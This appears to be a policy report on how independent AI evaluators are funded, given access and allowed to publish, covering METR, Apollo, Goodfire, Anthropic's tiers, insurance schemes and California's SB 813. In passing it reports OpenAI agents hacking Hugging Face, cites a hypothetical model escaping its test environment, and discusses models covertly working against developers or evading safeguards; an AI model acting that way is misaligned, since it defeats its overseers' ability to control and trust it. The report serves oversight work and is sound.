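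The standard bars the company under evaluation from having "organizational or financial control over the evaluator". It does not expressly forbid control by a competitor, which might want a harsh verdict. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that another clause still requires disclosure of a competitor's equity. The open letter is stricter here because it rules out ownership by frontier AI companies generally.

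Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. An evaluator may not know everything its donors own, and many ordinary investment funds hold technology shares. But the evaluator could reasonably ask any donor who provides more than, say, 5% of its income to declare direct holdings in AI developers.

Disclosure cannot remove an evaluator's hope that the developer will invite it back. Bak-Coleman is right that AEF-1 cannot address this, but neither can any other conflict-of-interest policy that binds only the evaluator. To address it, the developer would have to promise the evaluator access to several future models before seeing the first verdict.

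Other fields have rules that would close some of these gaps. Bak-Coleman notes that the journal *PNAS* treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. American heart associations let an expert with ties to a competing product join the discussion, but not vote on the recommendations affected. The second rule would suit AI because the field is small and a cooling-off period could exclude much of it. A former employee could explain the company's systems to the evaluation team, while people without recent ties reached the verdict. If that person starts job talks with the company, they should leave the team altogether, because that conflict is easy to avoid.

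### Three current arrangements

| Rule | Accenture and Anthropic | METR and OpenAI | Goodfire and OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No frontier developer owns or governs the evaluator | No known breach | No known breach | Anthropic invested in 2025; any control is unknown |
| No other significant business with the developer | Breached | No known breach | No known breach |
| No reward depends on the findings | Not publicly established | No fee; no sign that credits depended on findings | Not publicly established |
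| Funding would survive a harsh verdict | Doubtful, since Anthropic pays | Likely, since donors pay the staff | Not publicly established |

Accenture's work for Anthropic fits the letter's rules worst. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the evaluation. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, and that each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. According to NPR, neither company's press release about the evaluation mentioned the potential conflict of interest.

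Accenture is large enough to survive losing Anthropic's business, and it has a reputation with other clients to protect. But the managers who run the joint group may depend on Anthropic in a way that the firm as a whole does not, as audit partners can depend on a single client. Accenture could give Faculty's evaluators a separate reporting line and bar the joint group's managers from influencing the evaluators' pay. That would help, but the arrangement would still break the letter's rule against other significant business.

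METR's unpaid inquiry into the Hugging Face breach raises a smaller financial concern. The three investigators behind METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) used about $400,000 of free OpenAI credits, according to a news report reposted in the California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*. That is a large gift to a small team, but METR could probably have paid for the credits itself, since they equal about 0.6% of the $71 million in commitments it announced the same month.

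Credits also limit which tools an evaluator can use. The investigators analysed the evidence with a model from the same family as the one that took part in the attack. If models in that family share a blind spot, the analysis could miss what the agents missed or hid. With a cash grant from a neutral fund, the investigators could also have used another developer's model, if OpenAI had allowed them to put its confidential records into that model.

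Goodfire, which studies how AI models work internally, took an investment from Anthropic in April 2025 and agreed to assess OpenAI's models in November 2026. Bak-Coleman points out that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. If Anthropic still holds its shares, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose them but would not forbid the assessment.

Goodfire might judge OpenAI too harshly because Anthropic owns shares in Goodfire, or too leniently if it hopes to sell itself to OpenAI. Mowshowitz relays a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is some evidence that hopes of a sale have little influence on Goodfire. The conflict of interest also matters less than it would for an evaluator that decides whether a model is released, because Goodfire's findings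 are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks the work looks much like contract work for OpenAI. However, ITPro groups Goodfire with METR, Apollo Research and Transluce as independent evaluators, and readers could easily give Goodfire's findings more weight than the arrangement justifies.

### METR's donors and the pull toward severity

METR's money comes mainly from philanthropy. In 2024 it was due to receive about $17 million through a collaborative fund, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). In August 2026 it announced commitments of about $71 million over the previous six months. CNBC compares this with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024, but a commitment may cover several years, and the Audacious grant alone was larger than METR's contributions for that year. Doubling the $71 million is therefore not a reliable way to estimate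 METR's annual income.

More money has not solved METR's staffing problem. *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* (Business Standard) reports that METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff and that its chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said it struggles to hire enough researchers. Donations can end an evaluator's reliance on fees sooner than they can produce the trained staff it needs.

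Critics disagree about which way this money might bias METR. In a widely read post on X, Bass (2026) argued that METR depends on Anthropic's success. He claimed that Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, had put Anthropic shares now worth more than $7.7 billion into a foundation that supplies most of the money for METR's wider network. He argued that the same money also pays for journalism that makes AI seem more frightening, which increases demand for evaluators. If he is right, one would expect METR to be lenient toward Anthropic but harsh about AI in general.

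Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* did not verify Bass's claims. It cites a Forbes estimate that the donated holding was at most 0.8% of Anthropic, which would be worth over $7 billion at the company's May 2026 valuation. Moskovitz replied that the shares were entirely in his foundation and brought him "no personal benefit". Alexander Berger runs Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker that Bass also links to METR. He replied that the shares had not literally gone to his organisation.

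Moskovitz's reply answers a charge of personal profit, but a foundation still has more to give away when its shares rise in value. Even so, any one verdict is likely to have little financial effect on METR. Suppose a harsh report lowers Anthropic's value by 1%, costing the foundation $77 million. If the foundation gives away 5% of its assets each year and METR gets a tenth of that, METR would lose about $385,000 a year. Bass therefore badly overstates the connection when he says METR is "on Anthropic's payroll". An evaluator would have more reason to worry if a major donor disliked its conclusions and withdrew all support.

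Who gets funded and hired may do more to make an evaluator severe than pressure does. People who fear AI are more likely to fund its evaluators, and may favour researchers who share that fear. Those researchers then hire colleagues with similar views. All of them can be sincere and still set the burden of proof higher than a disinterested expert would. Personal ties to AI companies may instead make evaluators more lenient. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, praises METR's candour about its staff's friendships with AI company employees, but argues that the independence rules for accountants, if applied to METR, would probably force it to step aside.

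METR agreed that the risk of sabotage from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, and concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol fell short of OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. These verdicts suggest that METR does not simply look for alarming results, since it had room to reach harsher conclusions in both cases. But they would also suit an evaluator that wanted to keep its access.

A better test would give evaluators with different funders the same evidence, with the developer's name removed where possible. If those funded by people worried about AI consistently demanded more proof than the others, that would support the critics' claim. In the meantime, a developer or government commissioning an evaluation could pair evaluators with different funders and ask them to publish their disagreements, which the forum's letter also encourages.

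### Letting an insurer choose

Proposals for licensed verifiers mostly let developers choose and pay their own evaluators. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, republished by the Institute for Law & AI, proposes compulsory liability insurance instead. A false pass could directly cost the insurer its own money, so it would have good reason to hire a strict evaluator, charge careless developers more, or refuse to cover them.

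Insurers may pay for safety work that developers would neglect. A post from LawAI, the same institute, gives the example of fire insurance. A homeowner who makes a house fire-resistant also protects the neighbours but gets nothing for doing so. A company that insures most of the street saves on claims from all the houses it covers, so it gains more from the improvement.

Trout (2024) outlines a compulsory programme for disasters, in which developers above a certain level of computing power would pay a risk-based fee for each training run. Independent experts would help model the risk. Trout recommends basing the fee on effective computing power, which is easier to measure than danger. But if the fee depended on nothing else, adding safeguards would not reduce it.

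Insurers have difficulty pricing rare catastrophes because they learn mostly from claims. Suppose five developers each operate for ten years without a catastrophe. Even if all 50 developer-years were independent and equally risky, an insurer could rule out only annual risks above about 6% (1 − 0.05^(1/50)) at 95% confidence. For $1 billion of cover, the expected annual loss could be between almost nothing and about $60 million. The insurer would have to rely on tests and expert judgement, so it too would define its own pass criterion.

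Insurers also often cannot see which models their customers use or whether the promised controls exist, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. Insurance against hacking took about 20 years to mature, and even then insurers priced the risk without developing ways to verify their customers' security. That is discouraging, but a law that requires AI insurance could also require developers to let insurers inspect them.

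The insurer's capital limits how much it has reason to spend on preventing a disaster. If there is a 1% annual chance of $100 billion in damage and the insurer can pay at most $5 billion, the expected damage is $1 billion a year, but the insurer's expected loss is only $50 million. It has no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention, even if more spending would greatly benefit the public.

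AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests raising more capital through catastrophe bonds. Investors put up money that a separate legal entity holds as collateral, and the developer pays them a regular return. If a defined catastrophe occurs, the collateral can cover losses even if the investors have since gone bankrupt. But somebody has to define the catastrophe and decide whether it has happened, and investors would have a strong incentive to argue for a narrow definition.

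Insurers could also compete on leniency. Suppose three insurers honestly estimate a developer's expected annual loss at $5 million, $10 million and $20 million, when the true figure is $10 million. If each bases its price on its estimate, the developer will probably buy from the one that underestimates the danger, just as bond issuers could shop for the best rating. If the annual chance of a catastrophe is 1%, that insurer has about a 90% chance of paying no claim in ten years, so its managers may have collected their bonuses and left before anyone learns the price was too low. An insurer could also win customers by asking for fewer tests.

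Competition is less dangerous where harms are frequent and moderate, because an insurer that sets its price too low soon has to pay claims. In one case, Wolf River Electric, a solar installer, sued Google for $110 million over inaccurate search results, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. After enough such disputes, insurers would learn which safeguards work. But AIG, WR Berkley and other insurers have asked for permission to limit their liability even for mistakes by chatbots and AI agents, so cover may be hard to find. If no private insurer would sell the compulsory cover, the requirement would amount to a ban unless the state provided it.

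Lawmakers who require insurance against catastrophes would need to set minimum testing and capital requirements themselves, so that no insurer could win business by dropping them. They would also need to let a third party assign the evaluator, at least until insurers have shown that they hire strict evaluators even when the developer can switch insurers.

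## Giving evaluators access and the right to publish

An evaluator that a neutral body assigns and pays still depends on the company it evaluates, because only the company can give it access to an unreleased model, the training records, and the staff who trained the model. The company can use this control to influence a verdict without paying anyone or asking for a particular answer.

### Influence without money

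METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face breach, conducted with a researcher from the nonprofit Redwood Research, shows that a company can limit what evaluators examine even when the evaluators are candid about those limits. OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period was sensible for studying the attack, but OpenAI's responders had already seen a warning sign in June, so an inquiry into whether the company could have prevented the attack would have had to start earlier. Checking OpenAI's account of the incident was also outside the scope, and METR did not see that account before publication (METR, 2026).

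The investigators also got better evidence because they had more time. Reuters reports that the visit was first planned for two days but grew to six, spread over three trips. The investigators got a more complete set of transcripts only on the last trip, after they had pointed out gaps in the data.

A company can also affect the findings by choosing whom an evaluator interviews. Suppose 200 people at the invented company worked on a model and ten of them know of a serious fault. An evaluator who interviews 20 of the 200 at random has about a 66% chance of meeting at least one of the ten. If the company chooses its 20 most senior safety staff instead, the chance could be close to zero. This could happen even if nobody meant to hide the fault, because the people who saw it may be junior engineers.

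An evaluator can object to a withheld document only if it knows the document exists. The company could give the evaluator an index of all test reports and incident records, including those it refuses to hand over.

The company may then comment on the draft. METR and Redwood changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report after hearing from OpenAI, though they said OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. Even a change of emphasis can matter, because far more people read the summary of a 91-page report than the pages near its end.

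Finally, evaluators want to be invited back. METR and Redwood told Reuters that the risk of deterring developers from bringing in outsiders after serious incidents had shaped their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. Their motive was partly public-spirited, because the public loses if developers stop inviting investigators. But an evaluator can apply the same reasoning to every report, and it will always favour softer wording.

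### A report that needed the company's approval

OpenAI had more formal power over METR's June 2026 report on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR did the work under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text. METR had an informal understanding that the teams would check only for confidential information, and said it had changed no conclusions, takeaways or tone because of their review. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR based its view of the model partly on benchmark scores and incident reports from OpenAI, so this right covered much of what readers would most want to know.

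METR defended the arrangement as a reasonable way to prevent accidental leaks and to test methods without the friction of formal oversight. It also warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability". Both points are fair, but the communications team's role is harder to justify, because that team exists to protect the company's reputation, and engineers and lawyers can identify trade secrets without its help.

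Letting companies block reports can mislead the public even if every published report is accurate. Suppose evaluators complete 20 assessments, of which 12 are reassuring and 8 are worrying, and companies block half of the worrying ones. The public then sees 16 reports, 75% of which are reassuring, although only 60% of the assessments were. Readers could correct for this only if they knew there had been 20 assessments. Contracts should therefore let evaluators announce when an assessment begins and say so if it ends without a report.

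### Anthropic's three tiers

Amodei and Altman both promised in September that embedded evaluators, who work inside the company temporarily, would control their own findings. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control as late as 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, criteria and conclusions, but it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval of the full text of reports.

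On 15 October Anthropic announced a scheme with three tiers.

- **Tier 1** evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is at this level and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report.
- **Tier 2** evaluators see more and can publish without approval, but Anthropic can require redactions.
- **Tier 3** evaluators have the same publication rights, plus access close to an employee's. METR is the only one so far.

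The six METR staff have company computers, office space, and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic employees can talk to them as they would to a colleague working on the same risks. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture. Clubic reports that Anthropic fears leaks of the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies. It also reports that Anthropic generally tries to share such details, after internal approval, when the need is great enough.

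Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or company practices. It can require cuts only in narrow categories fixed beforehand. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a cut was justified, as long as it does not reveal what was removed, according to Infobae. This arrangement goes well beyond the June terms with OpenAI, under which METR relied on an informal understanding.

New evaluators have weaker rights in tier 1 because Anthropic wants to see that they can keep secrets and do the work. But an evaluator that hopes for promotion to tier 2 has a reason to please Anthropic, which will decide whether to promote it. Anthropic could weaken this incentive by publishing the conditions for promotion in advance and basing them only on security and competence.

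Anthropic also requires the embedded team to keep its work from the rest of METR, including researchers who collaborate with the company on other projects. This lowers the risk of a leak, but it also prevents the team's colleagues from checking its reasoning against the evidence.

METR published two reviews of the August risk report after the scheme began, and neither was noticeably timid. But Anthropic admitted that it had redacted a lot from the investigation accompanying the second review, which is a warning that even a legitimate category of redaction can cover a great deal of text.

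### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI signed separate agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire and announced them on 16 November. In its post, quoted by ITPro, OpenAI promises access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including model checkpoints (saved versions from different stages of training), source code, training data and monitoring systems. Each assessor's access depends on its task.

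Apollo's terms are the most detailed. Six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months to judge whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether safeguards would catch them. Mowshowitz quotes the four claims Apollo will test: that training did not reward such behaviour, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that it would show in the models' reasoning. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but cannot ask for cuts simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions.

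Evidence from conversations is subject to stricter terms. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo can speak to, and if anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo can publish what an employee told it only if it can establish the point independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so. This rule protects readers from rumour, but to get an attestation Apollo has to tell OpenAI what it heard. If only a few people knew the fact, management could probably guess who said it.

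METR's first assessment covers misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR sets its own priorities within that run. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed in October. METR had wanted access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions.

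| Arrangement | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's June report on GPT-5.6 Sol | The model, through an interface; some internal information | OpenAI had to approve the text |
| Anthropic, tier 1 | Enough for a narrow investigation | Anthropic must approve |
| Anthropic, tier 3 | Close to that of internal risk teams, with three exclusions | No veto; cuts in fixed categories, which METR can criticise |
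| OpenAI and Apollo | Selected models, data and records; approved staff | Cuts for confidentiality; extra conditions on what staff say |
| OpenAI and METR | Checkpoints and records from one training run | Cuts for confidentiality |
| OpenAI and Transluce | Approved models, documents and researchers | Transluce has editorial control; OpenAI can request cuts |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | Model internals during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, some of them public |

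Critics quickly compared these terms with Altman's September promise of "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She argued that staff "help you find your blind spots". Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, objected that the company has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate. Mowshowitz shared the concern about access but hoped the programme would lead to something better.

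OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the assessors were getting deep access to the tools and models that matter most for the claims they are testing.

The reply is a reasonable defence of a pilot, but it does not answer the complaint about the promise, since Altman had no standards to go by in September either. OpenAI's programme improves on the June terms because it no longer claims approval of the whole text and it brings in four organisations with different skills. OpenAI also has good reasons to keep outsiders from reading every Slack message, since staff may discuss customers or their own health there. It could instead let assessors read the channels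 where staff discuss the model under assessment and interview a random sample of the people who worked on it.

### The dismissal of three safety employees

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety or alignment. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face inquiry. OpenAI and its former employees disagree about why it dismissed them.

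In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong or put anything in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believes the real reason was his repeated warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni said he was told that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking intellectual property. He denied ever doing so. A letter from the three researchers, described in Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), says that Balesni took care to remove sensitive details from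 material before sharing it.

OpenAI's statement of 9 October appears in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The company said a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. It denied that the firings had anything to do with raising safety concerns or speaking out. It did not describe the violations, and said it generally keeps employment matters private.

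The two accounts may conflict less about METR than they seem to. Giving METR something that company policy forbade employees to share would be both communication with an evaluator and mishandling of sensitive information. If that is what OpenAI alleges, both accounts include contact with evaluators as part of the reason, and the dispute is over whether OpenAI had authorised what the employees shared. OpenAI may also have evidence of something unrelated to METR. An outsider would need to see the written policy, Korbak's instructions as METR's contact, and the messages in question to tell which explanation is right.

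The dismissals can affect evaluations whichever account of them is right. Balesni wrote on X that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders (CNBC, 2026). He has an interest in the dispute, and there is no independent measure of how many employees feel this way. But an employee who does not know why Korbak was dismissed cannot tell which conversations with an evaluator are safe, and will probably say less.

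A company could reduce that uncertainty by giving each contact a written list of what they may share with an embedded evaluator, and promising not to punish good-faith disclosures that fall within the list. If the company wants to dismiss someone who has recently worked with an evaluator, non-executive directors could review the evidence first. This would delay dismissing a real leaker, but the company could suspend the person's access in the meantime.

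### Access levels and assurance levels

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) gives one scale for comparing arrangements like these. It covers how deeply evaluators can access the model, how much the company tells them, and how much time they have. It combines the first two into three access levels.

| Level | What the evaluator can do with the model | Information | Where it might suit |
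|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send queries and read the outputs, sometimes with the model's reasoning ("black-box") | Minimal | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2 | See some internals, such as the probabilities behind each word ("grey-box") | Substantial | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | See all internals and retrain the model ("white-box") | Comprehensive | A step change, or a release that depends on the result |

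More access mainly reduces false negatives, where an evaluator misses a dangerous ability that exists. It can also correct overestimates of a danger, because evaluators with more time and context can re-run and debug their tests. Evaluators have had anywhere from less than a week before release, as Apollo did with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, to more than 20 business days.

Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that an evaluator with deep access could leak a company's secrets or unintentionally carry know-how to a rival, and that supervising the evaluator takes staff time. They suggest borrowing safeguards from other industries, such as temporary accounts, access limited to what each person needs, and a liaison inside the company. Korbak's experience as a liaison shows that people in that role also need protection.

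METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol was close to AL1. It used the model through an interface, could read the raw reasoning, and could test a version without the usual guardrails, but the last two still count as black-box access on the scale. OpenAI's November agreements are more mixed. Goodfire's study of model internals comes close to AL3, while Apollo's selected checkpoints and training records look more like AL2. Apollo's four months and Transluce's six weeks are long for the field. Anthropic gives METR information close to AL3, except on the architecture, but whether METR's access to the model is white-box depends on what Anthropic's own risk teams can do.

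Access levels do not cover interviews with staff or the right to publish, so a company could grant AL3 and still veto the report. Brundage and colleagues' scale comes closer to what a reader needs, because it grades how much confidence an audit can justify. Its four AI Assurance Levels range from time-limited audits of a particular system (AAL-1) to continuous verification that would withstand deception by the company (AAL-4).

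OpenAI's programme belongs near the bottom of that scale, because each assessor examines a limited question and OpenAI selects much of the evidence. Anthropic's third tier is probably somewhat higher, because METR can follow a lead through internal systems and can examine incidents and company practices as well as models. Neither programme is close to AAL-4, because a company that wanted to deceive its evaluators could still hide conversations or files from them.

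The small number of evaluators is a further limit. Anthropic compares its scheme to banking, where regulators place examiners inside the largest banks, but admits the parallel is imperfect. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs replied, in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, that large banks get teams of resident examiners and that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He still preferred the scheme to nothing, and suggested judging it by whether the number of evaluators grows with the models' capabilities.

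### A redaction rule

Evaluators learn things that nobody should publish, so any contract that gives them deep access needs a rule for cuts. The hard cases are secrets that also bear on the risk, such as the amount of computing power behind a model, which helps outsiders to judge how capable it might be. The invented company could adopt this text:

> The company may require a cut only if a passage contains instructions that would help someone cause serious harm, an unrepaired security fault, customer or personal data, legally privileged advice, or a technical secret listed in the annex to this contract. It may not cut a conclusion about risk, the fact or date of an incident, a breach of its own policies, or a refusal of access. It has ten working days to request cuts and must give the category and reason for each. The evaluator marks every cut, names its category, and says whether the missing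 passage affects the conclusions. If the evaluator disputes a cut, it publishes on time without the passage and marks the cut as disputed. A referee then decides within ten working days whether to restore the passage. A cut for a security fault ends when the company repairs the fault, or after 90 days unless the referee extends it.

Suppose the evaluator reports in a draft that a model escaped from its test environment in 3 of 200 runs by using a fault in a named piece of software, and that staff took nine days to notice. The company can cut the software's name until it repairs the fault. It has to leave in the number of escapes and the nine-day delay, because these details embarrass the company but would not help an attacker.

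In harder cases, the referee can ask whether the company would have cut the same detail from a favourable report. For example, if the company has publicised the size of its training run in a blog post, it cannot easily claim the figure is secret when an evaluator uses it to argue that the model is dangerous.

Existing arrangements contain parts of this rule. Anthropic's terms with METR set fixed categories for cuts and let METR criticise a cut. METR's Hugging Face report opens with a statement that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions "except where explicitly noted". But when a company and an evaluator disagree over a cut, readers cannot easily judge who is right without seeing the text, so someone outside the dispute has to see it.

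METR has reviewed the cuts Anthropic made to reports that Anthropic wrote. METR (2025) read the full version of a sabotage risk report and found the cuts justified on balance and accurately marked in the public text. In a later review, METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's redactions against four criteria. METR could not referee cuts to its own reports, so the company and the evaluator could agree on a referee before the assessment starts, perhaps a retired judge with a technical adviser, and pay a fixed fee in advance so that payment does not depend on the rulings.

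The referee needs to see only the disputed passages and could read them on the company's premises, which should ease any concern that one more person could leak its secrets. The company might also object that a fixed list cannot anticipate every danger. A contract could let the referee approve a cut outside the listed categories, lasting at most 30 days, if publication would create a serious and immediate risk. The same exception could cover the rare case in which the mark itself would alert an attacker, such as a note that a report on a widely used product omits an unrepaired fault.

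## Licensing evaluators by law and limiting regulators that interpret their own rules

A contract can give an evaluator deep access and the right to publish, but the company can decline to sign the next one. A legislature can remove that choice by licensing private evaluators and requiring developers to hire one, or by giving the work to a public agency. Somebody in government then has to judge whether the evaluators are strict enough.

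### Regulatory markets

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, whose company would be among those regulated, have proposed a detailed design for licensed evaluators. The idea dates to *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2023) argue that governments lack the technical skill to turn broad goals into tests, while industry bodies have the skill but no democratic authority to decide how much risk the public should bear. The design therefore divides the work among three parties.

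1. Government sets the outcome, as a number (such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars) or as a principle. It licenses private regulators that can show that their methods achieve it.
2. The private regulators write the detailed requirements, build the tests and check the developers.
3. Developers must buy these services from a licensed regulator, but they can choose which one and can switch.

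Competition is supposed to attract money and engineers to develop better ways of testing AI. Hadfield and Clark do not expect civil servants to invent these methods.

They sketch how this would work for biological weapons. A licensing agency would ask whether an applicant's testing "warrants high confidence" that a model cannot give terrorists significant help, even against state-of-the-art attempts to extract it. An expert group would decide what counts as high confidence or state of the art, and refine those definitions as it saw more of the licensees' work. The licensees would write the tests, run them and issue the verdicts, while the expert group would interpret the outcome that licensees had to achieve.

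Hadfield and Clark expect licensees to compete on cost and efficiency but not on quality, because a licensee that failed to achieve the outcome set by the government would lose its licence. This works only if the government detects such failures. Otherwise, developers can move to the least demanding licensee, as drivers can with vehicle inspectors.

Some differences in outcomes are much easier for the government to notice than others. Suppose a strict licensee's self-driving cars have 100 crashes a year and a lenient licensee's cars have 150 over the same distance. The government could see the difference within a year. Now suppose two licensees each oversee three AI developers for five years, and the annual chance of a catastrophe is 1% per developer under the strict licensee and 2% under the lenient one. The strict licensee has an 86% chance of overseeing no catastrophes in that time, and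 the lenient one has a 74% chance. The government would most likely see no catastrophe from either and learn almost nothing about which was stricter.

Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that licensed private regulators might help developers cheat, and that governments might not pay for proper oversight. They cite the credit rating agencies, which had no formal government oversight before the financial crisis, and the underfunded supervision of Boeing. They hope a government could more easily watch five or ten private regulators than 1,000 companies. But only a handful of companies build frontier AI, so licensing would not reduce the number of organisations to watch. Hadfield and Clark also concede that two or three developers could hardly support a competitive market of regulators.

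They suggest that rival licensees would expose each other's cheating. A strict licensee that was losing clients would have good reason to do so. But if every licensee had relaxed its tests a little, each might prefer to keep quiet.

### How to pay a watchful licensee

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both eyes open*, used a game-theory model to study how a government could make private regulators careful. In the model, each regulator first decides whether to pay for good detection methods. AI companies see that decision and then choose whether to develop their systems safely. A company that skips safety work moves faster and may win the market, but it risks a disaster, and a regulator with good detection methods may catch it and slow it down.

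Bova and colleagues found that paying regulators a bounty for each unsafe company they catch is self-defeating. Companies behave well when they see a capable regulator, so that regulator catches nobody and earns no bounty, although it has paid for its methods. Regulators then have no reason to invest in such methods, and companies can go back to neglecting safety.

Bova and colleagues recommend paying regulators every time, unless the government finds that they missed unsafe behaviour they should have caught. In a simplified example with invented numbers, good detection costs a licensee $1 million and the government pays it $4 million, so a careful licensee keeps $3 million. A careless one saves the $1 million, but its clients behave unsafely, and it loses the whole payment if the government notices. If the chance of that is d, the careless licensee expects to keep 4 × (1 − d) million dollars,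 so being careful pays better only when d is above 25%. If the government never notices, all licensees get the same fee and the payment gives them no reason to be careful.

The model matches companies with regulators, whereas Hadfield and Clark would let companies choose. That choice would make matters worse, because a careful licensed regulator could also lose its clients. However, Bova and colleagues find that when the risks are uncertain, a regulatory market can balance safety against overregulation better than direct government regulation, as long as the government stays vigilant.

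The result also shows why a licensing agency should not judge licensees by how many models they fail. A licensee that has never failed a model may have deterred its clients from breaking the rules, or it may not be looking for violations. The agency needs its own evidence, such as planted cases or second assessments, to tell which is true.

### California's SB 813 as signed

California's governor signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The office of Sen. McNerney, the bill's author, calls it the first such AI safety law in the country and says it takes effect on 1 January. The final law contains no safety standards and no state commission to write them, though some summaries still describe such a commission.

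The chaptered text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to create a process for designating independent verification organizations. Applicants propose the benchmarks, technologies, metrics and methods they will use. The agency must consider their technical expertise, how they manage conflicts of interest, and whether they are free from the control of the companies they assess. The organizations may accept payment from those companies at reasonable market rates, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the result.

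The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation. It must consider grounds such as misleading statements, conflicts of interest, poor records and cybersecurity lapses. Passing a model that later proves dangerous is not on the list, although the agency could treat a bad enough mistake as evidence of incompetence.

The bill changed substantially before it passed. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes a version that gave civil immunity for harm caused by AI that a designated private body had certified. The immunity was gone by the summer of 2026. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) describes a seven-member commission that would write one standard for legal compliance and a more demanding one for safety, which verifiers would have applied. The author removed the commission and both standards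 on 24 August, and the Assembly passed the bill six days later by 67 to 6, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026).

Without those standards, evaluators have to decide nearly everything in the pass criterion. For example, an applicant could propose giving a model one attempt at each of 40 hacking puzzles and passing it if it solves no more than half. The agency could reject the application or publish criteria that rule out such a method, but the legislature did not tell it how to judge whether a method is sound.

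The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group whose members include OpenAI, made this objection the day after the amendments. It also pointed out that applicants don't need minimum experience or independent validation of their methods. The alliance had an interest in defeating the bill and preferred that companies assess their own systems, but its criticism is accurate. California now relies on one agency for the rigour that the commission was supposed to provide.

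There is a reasonable case for leaving methods out of a statute, because individual tests can become too easy within months. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, the nonprofit that sponsored SB 813, praised a similar federal bill and argued that "trying to write the perfect rules and freezing them in place won't work." His argument is less persuasive for the burden of proof or the level of acceptable risk, which need not change whenever a test does. The agency could require every applicant to state both in advance and leave the choice of tasks open.

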